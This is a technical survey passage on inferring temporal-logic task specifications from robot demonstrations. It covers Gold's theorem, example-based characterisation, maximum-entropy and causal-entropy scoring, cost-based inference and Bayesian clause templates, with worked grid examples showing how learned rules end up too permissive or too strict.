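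Roy and colleagues tested the method on 12 formulas based on common patterns. For each, they generated 10,000 acceptable traces of ten steps and searched for a formula of size at most n = 10, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The loop returned a formula at least as strict as the original in three cases. A second version, which has the solver search directly for a trace that the current formula accepts and the new one rejects, did so in five cases and ran almost three times as fast. A full guarantee for n = 10 would require considering traces of up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps, so the researchers considered only traces of up to eight steps and gave up the guarantee.

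In the other nine and seven cases, the result was too permissive, even though the method looks for strict formulas. Two of the originals, as written, have more than ten subformulas, so the bound may have excluded them. Even within the bound, a formula can be as strong as possible without implying the original, as with the formulas `a` and `F b`. A formula that is at least as strict as the original can still be wrong, because it may reject traces that the original accepts.

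In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied their method to 10,000 traces from a simulated drone, divided into three groups meant to represent different flying strategies. One of the resulting formulas means that the drone either always glides or never glides, and another that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. They report that the groups were not separable and that the formulas described the whole dataset. The formulas are informative as descriptions of the recordings. Used as a specification, however, the first would forbid the drone to glide for only part of a flight, which probably nobody wanted.

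### Gold's theorem

More traces would rule out some of the six formulas for the three-trace example. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied whether a person or machine given enough sentences from a language would always learn the right language. His argument applies to any sets of sequences, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a simple version of it.

In Gold's model, the learner receives an endless sequence of acceptable traces that includes every one at least once. After each trace, it guesses a specification. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold called this identification in the limit. A class of specifications is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every specification in the class, whatever the order of the traces.

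By the theorem, no learner can learn a class that contains both an infinite chain of specifications L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, and their union L∞. Each specification in the chain accepts everything the previous one accepts and more, and L∞ accepts exactly the traces that at least one specification in the chain accepts.

LTLf contains many such chains. Let Lₖ be the rule that the robot steps on water at most k times. L₀ is ¬F water, L₁ is ¬F(water ∧ X F water), and each later formula has three more subformulas than the one before. Every trace is finite, so it contains finitely many water steps. L∞ therefore accepts every trace and is equivalent to "true".

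An adversary who chooses the order of the traces can make any learner fail. The adversary first shows only dry traces until the learner guesses L₀, which it must eventually do to succeed when L₀ is the right answer. The adversary then includes traces with one water step until the learner guesses L₁, then traces with two water steps, and so on, making sure that every trace eventually appears. If the learner never guesses some Lₖ, the adversary keeps showing traces from Lₖ forever, and the learner fails on Lₖ. If the learner guesses every Lₖ in turn, it changes its guess infinitely often on a valid sequence for "true", so it fails on "true".

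Gold originally stated that no learner can learn a class containing every finite set of sequences and at least one infinite set. LTLf without a size bound also meets this condition, since a formula can specify any finite set of traces, and the formula "true" accepts infinitely many.

Gold's theorem applies to every possible learner, including one that prefers simple formulas or treats the absence of some kind of trace as evidence that it is forbidden. Johnson makes this point against the philosophers Fiona Cowie and Jesse Prinz, who had proposed such strategies as an answer to Gold. But the theorem also requires the learner to succeed on every order of presentation, however contrived, and Johnson argues that this makes it a poor model of how children learn to speak. Robot demonstrators aren't trying to mislead the learner either, so learning from their recordings may often work, but nothing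 guarantees it without further assumptions.

The result changes when the learner also sees unacceptable traces. If it eventually sees every possible trace, correctly labeled as acceptable or unacceptable, it can always guess the first formula in a fixed list of all LTLf formulas that agrees with the data so far. Some trace will eventually rule out each wrong formula listed before the first correct one, so the learner settles on a correct formula.

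### What a size bound restores

In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning from acceptable traces alone. As Johnson states it, a class of specifications is learnable if and only if every specification L in it accepts some finite set of traces T that no strictly stronger specification in the class accepts in full. Such a set protects the learner from settling on a specification that is too permissive, because once all of T has appeared, nothing in the class stronger than L fits the data.

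In the water example, "true" has no such set. If k is the largest number of water steps in any trace in T, then Lₖ accepts all of T and is strictly stronger than "true".

A size bound solves this problem because, with a fixed list of propositions, there are only finitely many formulas up to size n. For each of these formulas that is strictly stronger than L, we can choose one trace that L accepts and the stronger formula rejects. These traces form a finite set T, so Angluin's condition holds. Written in the form above, Lₖ has size 3k + 3, so a bound of 15 ends the chain at four water steps. One acceptable trace with five water steps would refute all of the formulas in this chain, but not "true".

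A learner that always returns a strongest fitting formula then identifies the intended specification in the limit. The demonstrations eventually eliminate every formula that rejects an intended trace. The remaining formulas accept every trace the intended one does, so the intended one is the strongest of them. This assumes that some formula within the bound expresses the intended specification, and that the demonstrators eventually produce the traces needed for these eliminations. Recordings alone can't confirm either assumption.

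Even if both assumptions are true, the learner can't tell when it has finished. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes this as a basic feature of Gold's model. If the intended rule allows at most two water steps, a thousand recordings that obey it will also obey a rule that allows three. No fixed number of recordings is enough because, as Johnson notes, a sequence can start with any number of recordings that fit two candidate rules.

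The encyclopaedia article *Language identification in the limit* describes a stricter standard of Gold's, finite identification, in which the learner must announce after finitely many steps that it is correct. If "true" is one of the candidate formulas, a learner given only acceptable traces can never safely announce any other formula, because "true" fits any data. Such traces therefore cannot prove that a rule exists, though they can prove that nothing is forbidden, by refuting every formula within the bound except "true".

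### What finitely many labelled traces can settle

Using both positive and negative traces can rule out formulas that are too permissive as well as those that are too restrictive. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) studies when a finite set of labelled traces fits only one formula, counting equivalent formulas as one. Any learner that fits such a set would return that formula or an equivalent one, regardless of how it chooses among candidates.

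In full LTLf this never happens. For any formula and any finite set of labelled traces, take a new trace that is longer than all of them and reverse the formula's verdict on that trace alone. The result is another LTLf specification that agrees with all the examples. A smaller set of operators may not be able to express such exceptions, so ten Cate and colleagues examined which sets allow finitely many examples to determine every formula. For finite traces with at least two propositions, they found six such sets, along with their subsets. In this list, "later" means at some step after the present one, whereas "eventually" includes the present:

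- "later", "next", "and", and the constant "true"
- "eventually", "or", "true" and "false"
- "eventually", "not", "true" and "false"
- "eventually", "later", "next" and "true"
- "next" and "not"
- "later" and "not"

None of these sets contains "until", and none contains both "and" and "or". The third can express "never touch lava" (¬F lava) and "reach a recharge tile" as separate rules, but no set on the list can join the two with "and".

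Finite examples can fail to identify a rule even when formulas combine only "eventually" and "and". The rule F(office ∧ coffee) requires the robot to be in the office while holding coffee at some moment. A rival rule requires the robot to be in the office, then hold coffee at the same step or later, then be in the office again at the same step or later, and so on for 1,000 conditions. Any robot that holds coffee in the office satisfies both rules, since a single moment can meet all 1,000 conditions. A robot that never holds coffee in the office needs at least 1,000 steps to satisfy the rival. Both rules therefore reject an unacceptable trace of 50 steps, and for any finite set of examples, a rival with enough conditions agrees with all of them.

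Whether a set of examples is enough to identify a formula also depends on which alternatives the learner considers. ten Cate and colleagues give the example of p ∧ X p, which says that p holds at the first two steps. If formulas can use only "next" and "and", three labelled two-step traces are enough. The trace with p at both steps is labelled acceptable, and the two with p at only one step are labelled unacceptable. If formulas can also use "or", then (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits the same traces, because q is false throughout them.

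They contrast this with a weaker guarantee that depends on the learner. A characteristic sample is a set of labelled traces from which a particular learner infers the right formula, and still infers it however many correctly labelled traces are added. Every LTL formula has such a sample for a learner that tries formulas in a fixed order. A solver that returns the smallest formula is such a learner if it also breaks ties in a fixed order. For it to return the three grid rules, the sample would have to rule out every wrong formula with fewer than 15 subformulas, and every wrong formula with exactly 15 that comes earlier in the order.

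A person can also label patterns instead of single traces. Two patterns single out the coffee rule even among all LTL formulas over the two propositions. Every trace that contains a step with both office and coffee is acceptable, and every trace without such a step is unacceptable. Ten Cate and colleagues call these schematic examples and prove that finitely many of them can determine any formula built from "later", "and", "or", "true" and "false". To label each one, a person must judge infinitely many traces at once, which in the coffee case amounts to stating the rule.

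## Inferring a task from how the demonstrator chose to act

A learner that fits formulas to traces treats a demonstration as one more acceptable trace and ignores what else the demonstrator could have done. Those alternatives can be evidence of a rule, as when a wet robot visits a drying tile before the charger even though it could have gone straight there. To use this evidence, a learner needs a model of which options the demonstrator had, how reliably they choose well, and what they would do if the rule didn't exist, and any error in that model carries over into the specification.

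### Comparing demonstrations with random actions

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who devised the coloured grid, score a formula by comparing p, the probability that the demonstrator's trace satisfies it, with q, the probability that a trace of uniformly random actions does.

Many distributions over traces give the demonstrator the same probability p of satisfying the formula. The researchers choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no other assumption about the demonstrator. This distribution keeps the relative frequencies that random actions would produce among the traces that satisfy the formula, and among those that violate it, but rescales the two groups to total p and 1 − p. If random actions satisfy the formula with probability q and produce a particular trace with probability r, the demonstrator produces that trace with probability r × p/q if it satisfies the formula, and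 r × (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

The factor r is the same for every formula, so it cancels when the learner compares formulas. If k of n demonstrations satisfy a formula, what remains is

score = (p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The learner estimates p as k/n. It gives a score of zero to any formula with p < q, because otherwise a formula and its negation would always tie. If all the demonstrations satisfy the formula, p = 1 and the score is (1/q)ⁿ.

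Suppose random actions have a 0.5 probability of satisfying the intended grid rules and a 0.05 probability of satisfying a stricter formula that makes even dry robots visit a drying tile before recharging. Five robots get wet, dry off and recharge, so they satisfy both formulas. The intended rules score (1/0.5)⁵ = 32, and the stricter formula scores (1/0.05)⁵ = 3,200,000. The learner therefore favours the wrong formula by a factor of 100,000, and each further demonstration of this kind multiplies that factor by ten.

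A dry robot that goes straight to the charger violates the stricter formula. A learner that must fit every trace would reject the formula after one such trip. This score allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, so several such trips may not rule the formula out.

| Demonstrations | Score of the intended rules | Score of the stricter formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 wet robots that dry off | 32 | 3,200,000 |
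| the same 5, and 1 dry robot that recharges directly | 64 | about 226,000 |
| the same 5, and 6 such dry robots | 2,048 | about 2,220 |
| the same 5, and 7 such dry robots | 4,096 | about 1,320 |

At these rates, the intended rules only take the lead with the seventh dry robot.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove the general result behind the first row. When formulas are nested, so that each accepts everything the previous one accepts, and the same demonstrations satisfy them all, the strictest formula scores highest because it has the lowest q. They use this result to shorten the search. The result also implies that, among nested formulas that fit the demonstrations equally well, the score always errs towards rules that are too restrictive. If the hypothesis class is unlimited and every demonstration counts as correct, the highest-scoring formula is the one that accepts only the recorded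 traces.

### The grid experiment

The researchers turned to formulas because of a failure in reward learning. They removed the water and drying tiles from the grid and applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for finding a reward that explains demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, which multiplies a reward's value by 0.69 for each step of delay, an agent maximising the learned reward avoided lava and recharged. When they then removed one recharge tile, an agent maximising the same reward went through the lava.

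Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose recharging is worth 10, touching lava carries a penalty of 1, and both are discounted by a factor of 0.69 per step. A safe charger three steps away is worth 10 × 0.69³ ≈ 3.3. Another charger is also three steps away, but the first step is onto lava, so that route is worth about 3.3 − 0.7 = 2.6 and the agent takes the safe one. If the safe charger disappears and the next safe one is seven steps away, the safe route is worth only 0.7, so the agent crosses the lava. The penalty kept the agent off lava on the original grid only because a safe charger was close. A formula that forbids lava would rule out the lava route however far away the safe charger was.

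In the main experiment, the robot already had the rules for recharging and avoiding lava, and an operator gave five demonstrations to teach it the drying rule. The learner returned exactly the intended rule from a hypothesis class of 930 candidates. It took about 95 seconds and computed q for only 172 of them.

The candidates also included the stricter rule that every robot must dry off before recharging. By the theorem on nested formulas, the method would have chosen that rule if it had fitted the same demonstrations, so at least one of the five robots must have recharged without visiting a drying tile. The inference succeeded only because the operator included such a trip. An operator who wanted to illustrate drying could easily have left it out.

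### Demonstrators who can slip

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, explain that when actions have uncertain effects, the maximum-entropy model wrongly lets the predicted demonstrator's choices depend on events that haven't happened yet. On a windy grid, for example, the model discounts the chance of slipping, so it doesn't predict that a robot will correct its course after a slip.

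Their replacement uses causal entropy, which makes each choice depend only on the past. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode:

- A finished trace has value θ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.
- The value Q of an action is the average value of the situations it may lead to.
- The demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q).
- The value of a situation is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions.

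The rationality coefficient θ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If θ = 10 and the demonstrator's two options for the last move succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the odds of picking the better one are e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7 to 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are about 3,000 to 1. In this model, choices that barely affect the chance of success are close to random, so they reveal little about the task.

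Because the causal model evaluates choices instead of outcomes, it can infer the task even from a failed attempt. In one test, both models received a single demonstration in which wind kept the robot from succeeding. Under the causal model, the true task was more than three times as likely as any of the three alternatives tested. The older model ranked the true task last, below even the formula "true".

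In a second test, a robot had ten steps to satisfy the three grid rules and a 1/32 chance of slipping left on each move. Five of the six unlabelled demonstrations succeeded. In the sixth, the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. For each set of rules, the table gives the logarithm of how many times more likely the demonstrations are under those rules than under random actions.

| Rules in the candidate | Relative log-likelihood |
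| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| avoid lava | −22 |
| recharge | 5 |
| don't recharge wet | −10 |
| avoid lava, recharge | 4 |
| avoid lava, don't recharge wet | −2 |
| recharge, don't recharge wet | 15 |
| all three | 27 |

The full task scores 12 higher than the runner-up, which means it makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as likely. A stricter formula no longer wins automatically. "Avoid lava" alone scores far worse than no rule at all, even though the five successful robots obeyed it, presumably because a robot following only that rule would seldom travel to a charger. Adding it to "recharge" lowers the score by 1, but adding it to "recharge" and "don't recharge wet" raises the score by 12. The evidence for one rule therefore depends on which other rules the candidate contains, and a learner that tests rules one at a time could discard a correct one.

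### Searching where the demonstrations are surprising

Both of these methods score candidates that somebody has already listed. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, a later method from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, searches among automata of any size. It uses the causal model to measure the surprise of a demonstration, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under a candidate task. The search repeats four steps:

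1. Sample a small automaton that agrees with a list of labelled traces. The list starts empty.
2. Compute how a demonstrator with that task would probably act, and how surprising the real demonstrations are by comparison.
3. Pick a point where a different path could have left the demonstrated one, and calculate whether making such departures more or less valuable would reduce the surprise. If less, sample a likely path that departs there and that the automaton accepts, and label it unacceptable. If more, label a rejected path acceptable.
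4. Add the new label to the list and sample another automaton. Keep it if the sum of its size and the surprise is lower than before, and sometimes even if it isn't. Every ten rounds, go back to one of the better candidates so far.

Suppose the current automaton requires only recharging and avoiding lava, but the recording shows the wet robot detouring to a drying tile. The start of the detour is then the most surprising move. The search samples the direct route, *water, recharge*, and labels it unacceptable, so the next automaton has to reject it. The label is a guess that no person has checked. It would make the demonstrator's behaviour more sensible, and later rounds can drop it.

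Two experiments tested the search on an 8-by-8 grid with a planning horizon of 15 steps. In one, the search used a single recording that ended before the robot reached the charger, and considered only automata that required recharging and avoiding lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the other, it used two complete recordings, one of a robot going straight to the charger and one of a robot that slipped, dried off and recharged, and considered every automaton over the four colours. In both, it found better automata than two simpler searches did, and found them sooner.

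Both of the best automata contained the drying rule. With two recordings, the search also learned that lava ends the task in failure, although neither robot had touched it. The clustering method of Baert and colleagues could not have learned this, because it only forms propositions about places where demonstrators spend time. Here the search was given the colours, and it could infer the lava rule because the robots had not taken the routes across lava that were open to them.

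The automata still differed from the true one, mainly in which continuations they accepted after the robot had visited one of the coloured tiles. The layout and the 15-step horizon made one tile on the left effectively a dead end, so different rules about what may follow led to the same behaviour. Many of these alternatives had exactly the same score. The researchers had also removed plain tiles from the traces and merged consecutive repeats of a colour to discourage automata that count. After this preprocessing, no learner could discover a limit on how many consecutive steps a robot may spend in water.

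### Hazards missing from the workspace

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem as a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to very similar behaviour in a workspace, a learner can't tell them apart without strong prior assumptions or other information. Their example is a task that requires the robot to avoid a certain kind of tile in a workspace that has no such tiles.

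The size of the problem is easy to calculate from the maximum-entropy score. Suppose all the demonstrations avoid lava and a learner compares a formula with and without the lava rule. If the grid has no lava, random actions satisfy both versions equally often, and the scores tie however many demonstrations there are. If lava occupies a far corner and 2% of the random traces that satisfy the other rules touch it, each demonstration favours the lava rule by a factor of 1/0.98. Five demonstrations favour it by a factor of 1.1, and a hundred by a factor of 7.5. A modest preference for short formulas could outweigh that and lead the learner to drop the rule.

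The omission does no harm on the grid used for the recordings. It matters when someone uses the formula to control a robot on another grid, where the shortest route to the charger crosses lava. The inferred specification is too permissive to rule out that route, and the original recordings contain no sign of the gap.

### Explaining a detour by its cost

The maximum-entropy models penalise a long route only if it makes success less likely, for instance by using up the available steps. *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) instead assumes that the demonstrator minimises an objective, such as path length, while satisfying an unknown formula. The method can learn both the formula and the regions that its propositions refer to.

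To find the regions, they use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions from optimisation theory. These conditions hold when no small change to a path would lower its cost without violating a constraint. Suppose a robot travels from (0, 0) to (4, 0) through one intermediate point (x, y), and its cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two steps:

x² + y² + (4 − x)² + y².

The intermediate point with the lowest cost is (2, 0), with a cost of 8. The demonstrator goes through (2, 1) instead, at a cost of 10. At that point the cost rises with y at a rate of 4y = 4, so moving down slightly would reduce it. If the demonstrator is optimal, some constraint y ≥ b must prevent that move.

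The KKT conditions represent the constraint's push as a number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier. The push must balance the slope of the cost, so λ = 4. A constraint can push only when the path is at its boundary, which the conditions express as λ(y − b) = 0. Since λ isn't zero, b = y = 1. If the task was to visit a box-shaped region, the region's lower edge is at height 1. The demonstration doesn't determine the other edges, except that the region must contain (2, 1).

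Chou and colleagues count a point as certainly inside a region only if it is inside under every set of boundaries that satisfies the conditions, and they define points that are certainly outside in the same way. In the example, (2, 1) is certainly inside, (2, 0.5) is certainly outside, and (2, 1.5) is undecided. A robot that relies only on the certain points is guaranteed to satisfy the formula, whichever boundaries are correct.

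The proof assumes that the learner knows the structure of the formula and the cost function, that the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions, and that the true regions have a shape the learner can represent. If the demonstrator went up to height 1 for a better view, the same calculation gives b = 1, and the method classifies (2, 0.5) as certainly outside a region that may not exist. Knowing the structure matters just as much, because an obstacle with its top edge at height 1 would produce the same detour. In one simulation, a quadrotor had to visit three regions and avoid a building. The method mislabelled one of the regions as the obstacle when given a single demonstration, but recovered the correct structure when given two or more.

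### Finding the formula's structure

When the structure is unknown, local conditions aren't enough, since even the formula "true" accepts every demonstration. Chou and colleagues therefore have a learner propose a small formula that fits the demonstrations, and a planner search for a lower-cost path that satisfies it. If such a path exists, the demonstrator would presumably have taken it, so the learner labels that path unacceptable and proposes another formula. The process stops when the planner finds no lower-cost path.

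People rarely find the lowest-cost path, so the method allows a demonstration to exceed the minimum cost by a fraction δ. If a demonstration costs 12 and δ = 0.1, the method treats only paths that cost less than 12/1.1 ≈ 10.9 as forbidden. If δ is too small, the method infers false rules from clumsy demonstrations, and if δ is too large, it misses real rules. If the planner always finds a lower-cost path when one exists, and the method's language contains a formula that explains the demonstrations as optimal to within δ, the method returns a shortest such formula, which may not be the intended one.

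In one experiment, a robot had to fetch a mug, then go to a coffee machine, then go to a goal, while avoiding obstacles. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the method inferred a formula that didn't require the robot to visit the coffee machine before the goal. The most efficient path on that floor plan followed this order anyway, so obeying the rule required no detour. On a second floor plan, a different order would have been more efficient, but the demonstrator doubled back to reach the coffee machine first. From the two demonstrations together, the method recovered the full rule.

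The same reasoning helps to exclude coincidences. In another simulation, a robot arm had to learn how to prepare a drink from two human demonstrations, both of which passed through a region irrelevant to the task. The learned formula correctly left out the region, partly because visiting it didn't increase the cost. For the same reason, a cost-based learner can also omit a safety rule if following it didn't increase the cost of the demonstrations.

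The largest test used a real robot arm and 15 propositions, nine of them about objects irrelevant to the task. The arm had to put a can of soup in a box, deliver the box upright, and then deliver a packet of crackers. From a single demonstration in virtual reality, the method returned the intended formula on its 14th attempt, after five minutes. However, limits on the operators made the search easier. It could use only those in the intended formula (four copies of "and", four of one purpose-built operator, and one of another) plus one "eventually".

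Chou and colleagues also propose a way to estimate δ. They fit a statistical distribution to the costs of repeated demonstrations and use its lower end to estimate the lowest possible cost. With 25 simulated demonstrations, this gave δ = 0.008, close to the true value of 0.007. The estimate depends on the demonstrations varying around the best path. If one person takes the same unnecessary detour 25 times, every cost includes the detour, and so does the fitted minimum. The estimated δ is then too small, and the learner infers a rule to explain the detour.

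### Requirement, preference, habit or surroundings

All of these methods assume that any regularity the model can't otherwise explain comes from the task. If a wet robot always dries off before recharging, the task might require it. But the operator might only prefer a dry robot or be acting out of habit, or the surroundings might leave no other route to the charger. The recording is *water, drying, recharge* in all four cases, but the specification should reject *water, recharge* only if the task requires drying.

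Suppose a learner believes that the direct route is open and that the operator takes the best permitted route 95% of the time. The learner then gives the detour a probability of 0.95 if there is a drying rule and 0.05 if there isn't. Each detour multiplies the learner's odds in favour of a rule by 19, and five independent detours multiply them by about 2.5 million. But if a loose cable blocks the direct route, the operator would take the detour with or without a rule. The correct factor is then 1 for any number of recordings, and each new recording of a detour adds to the learner's unjustified confidence in a rule.

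| What is true | What the learner assumes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cable blocks the direct route, and there is no drying rule | The direct route is open | A drying rule that is too restrictive |
| The operator prefers a dry robot but would accept a wet one | The operator cares only about rules and path length | A drying rule that is too restrictive |
| The operator used to work with a robot that had to be dry, and still dries this one | Every detour serves the current task | A drying rule that is too restrictive |
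| There is a drying rule, and the operator is skilled | The operator picks the best route only 60% of the time | Weak evidence, so the learner may omit the rule |
| There is a drying rule, and the drying tile is on the shortest route | The correct facts about the route and the operator | No evidence, so the learner may omit the rule |

In the fourth row, each detour multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and five detours multiply them by 7.6. The first and fourth rows show that the same recording can lead to opposite errors, depending on the learner's assumptions about the options and the operator's skill.

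A learner can also misjudge the options when it knows the map perfectly. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, this can happen when two actions have the same effect, for example because both push the robot into the same corner. The search may treat the choice of one as a rejection of the other and label the other path unacceptable. Since the two paths are equivalent, that label also applies to the demonstration. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fix this by treating actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

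*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) tries directly to separate intended regularities from accidental ones. Its learner infers rules such as "all cans are east of the oranges" from demonstrations of people arranging objects. It first collects all the rules, up to a size limit, that hold in every demonstrated arrangement. For each rule, it places the objects at random many times to estimate the probability that an object satisfies the rule by chance. It multiplies these probabilities over all the relevant objects in the demonstrations and keeps the rule if the product is below 0.05.

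If a random object satisfies a rule 60% of the time, six random objects would all satisfy it with probability 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047, so the learner keeps the rule. This calculation treats the six placements as independent, which Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. If the person moved the objects in two groups of three, they made only two choices, and the probability is 0.6² = 0.36. The threshold also applies to each rule separately, so if a thousand irrelevant rules each had a 4% chance of fitting all the arrangements, about 40 would pass.

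Random placement represents a person with no rule in mind, and Cuellar and colleagues report that it was a reasonable substitute in their study with human participants. But a person with no rule can still have habits, such as filling a box from the left, and a habit produces patterns that random placement almost never produces. The test can therefore rule out chance without showing that the person would object to a different arrangement.

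Changing the conditions can distinguish between some of these explanations. On the grid, removing the cable would show whether the operator still takes the detour, and moving the drying tile far away would show how strong a preference is. A habit could persist through both changes and be indistinguishable from a requirement until someone else demonstrates the task.

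## Formula templates and priors that build in errors

Most of the learners described so far search only formulas within limits set in advance, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with formula size. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) caps formula size so that the search ends and its results don't overfit. It also caps the nesting depth of temporal operators, because formulas with more than three levels are hard to read.

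A template is a stronger restriction because it fixes the form of the specification and leaves the learner only blanks to fill in. This makes long specifications feasible to learn, but if the template has no place for the intended rule, the learner will return a different one.

### Three kinds of clause

Bayesian specification inference is a well-documented example. Shah, Kamath and colleagues introduced it in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). Every specification it can return joins clauses of three kinds with "and":

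- **Always:** G τ. The proposition τ holds at every step.
- **Eventually:** π → F ω. If the condition π holds, the robot completes the subtask ω at some step.
- **Ordering:** π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁). If the condition for the first subtask holds, the robot doesn't complete the second subtask until it has completed the first.

One test was to set a dinner table with eight pieces around a centrepiece. The "always" clause requires the person's wrists to stay away from the centrepiece, the "eventually" clauses require each piece to reach its place, and the conditions encode the menu, so a dessert spoon is required only if there is dessert. A formula for this task can have up to 37 clauses: one "always", eight "eventually", and one ordering for each of the 28 pairs of pieces. The learner receives the propositions and the labelling function, and chooses only the clauses.

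### Three priors over orderings

The learner's belief in a formula is proportional to its prior, which is its probability before any demonstrations, times its likelihood, which measures how well it explains them. Each possible "always" or "eventually" clause has a prior probability of 0.8. For orderings, Shah and colleagues tried three priors:

- The single-chain prior puts all the subtasks in one sequence, and every sequence is equally likely.
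- The several-chains prior shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence at random places. Order matters only within each piece.
- The forest prior arranges the subtasks in trees. Each subtask comes before everything below it, and separate branches are independent.

| Intended ordering | Single chain | Several chains | Forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large plate, small plate, bowl, with the other pieces in any order | no | yes | yes |
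| Large plate before both fork and knife, which can go in either order | no | no | yes |
| Both plates before the bowl, with the plates in either order | no | no | no |

The requirement in the last row is ordinary, and the template can express it. But in a tree, everything above the bowl forms a single line, so even the forest prior allows only formulas that put the plates in a fixed order or drop one of the two rules. The formula for this requirement therefore has a prior probability of zero, which stays at zero whatever the demonstrations show.

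### A likelihood that doubles with every clause

A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one satisfies the whole formula. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely, so they give a demonstration that satisfies the formula a weight of 2ᴺ. A demonstration that violates it gets a small weight ε. If ten demonstrations all satisfy an extra clause, adding that clause multiplies the likelihood by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

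Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) point out in the journal version that this agrees with the maximum-entropy score if the demonstrator hardly ever errs and random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time. Half is a poor estimate for many clauses. On a grid without lava, for example, the maximum-entropy score gives the lava rule no support, but here each demonstration still doubles the rule's likelihood. The learner therefore tends to keep safety rules that the demonstrations never tested, which is useful, but it also keeps any irrelevant "always" clause that no demonstration violated.

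The researchers compared this with a likelihood that ignores complexity and gives the same weight to every formula that fits the demonstrations. The prior alone then determines how belief is divided among those formulas. Suppose a task has nine true "always" and "eventually" clauses. However many demonstrations the learner sees, formulas with all nine get only 0.8⁹ ≈ 13% of the belief, and the rest goes to formulas that omit at least one. In the experiments, this likelihood favoured simple, uninformative formulas, and the number of formulas in contention didn't shrink with more demonstrations.

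### When the intended rule is missing

The drying rule from the coloured grid doesn't fit the template. The template checks its conditions only in the initial state, so "if the robot is wet, it must dry off before recharging" would apply to a robot that starts wet but not to one that gets wet later.

If "not on lava" is a candidate for "always", and drying and recharging are subtasks, the learner has two main formulas to choose from. The short formula requires the robot to avoid lava and to recharge. The long one also requires every robot to visit a drying tile, and to do so before recharging. For formulas with at most four clauses, 2⁻¹⁶ is a reasonable value for ε. Without the prior, the likelihoods are as follows.

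| Demonstrations | Short formula | Long formula | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 wet robots that dry off | 2¹⁰ | 2²⁰ | long, by a factor of 1,024 |
| the same 5, and 1 dry robot that recharges directly | 2¹² | 2⁴ | short, by a factor of 256 |
| 50 wet robots and 10 dry ones | 2¹²⁰ | 2⁴⁰ | short, by a factor of 2⁸⁰ |

With more demonstrations, the learner assigns almost all probability to the short formula, which allows a robot to recharge while wet. The output doesn't indicate a problem, because the short formula fits all 60 recordings.

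Bayesian inference generally behaves this way. When a finite list of hypotheses omits the truth, belief still concentrates, under standard conditions, on whichever hypothesis is closest to the process that generated the data (*The Bayesian Way*, 2025). Jewson's review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), notes that the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, provided the prior doesn't exclude the truth. More data generally can't repair a wrong model, however, and the stated uncertainty becomes unreliable too.

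One remedy Jewson covers is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the learner less confident. With a power of 0.05, the factor of 2⁸⁰ in the table becomes 2⁴ = 16. The short formula is still favored, and the drying rule is still unavailable.

The designer could make the rule expressible by adding "the robot is not recharging while wet" to the candidates for "always", but only if someone has already thought of the rule.

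### The waypoint experiments

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that visits waypoints on a plane and avoids five threats, whose positions change with every demonstration. In the first scenario, the agent had to visit four waypoints in a fixed order. In the second, it had to visit waypoints 1, 3 and 5 in that order, and could visit 2 and 4 at any time. In the third, it could visit five waypoints in any order.

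| Scenario | Priors tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order | all three | The several-chains prior recovered the exact formula. The forest prior had not done so after 30 demonstrations. |
| Partial order | several chains, forest | With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable. |
| No order | several chains, forest | With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was the most probable. |

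The researchers left the single-chain prior out of the second scenario because it could not include the true formula, which they knew only because they had written that formula themselves. A user who didn't know the true formula could have used this prior and would still have received an answer, but it would have been wrong.

Suppose such a user collects 100 demonstrations with all five waypoints accessible. The rule permits 20 different sequences, so each should appear about five times. Say the most common appears nine times and the next eight times. A formula here can have up to 20 clauses, so a satisfying demonstration has weight 2²⁰ and a violating one, as before, has weight 2⁻⁸⁰. The one extra demonstration therefore favors the most common sequence over the next by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. The learner would assign almost all the probability to a sequence that 91 of the 100 demonstrations violate.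 Counting the violations would reveal this error, but it would not reveal the problem with the short formula on the grid.

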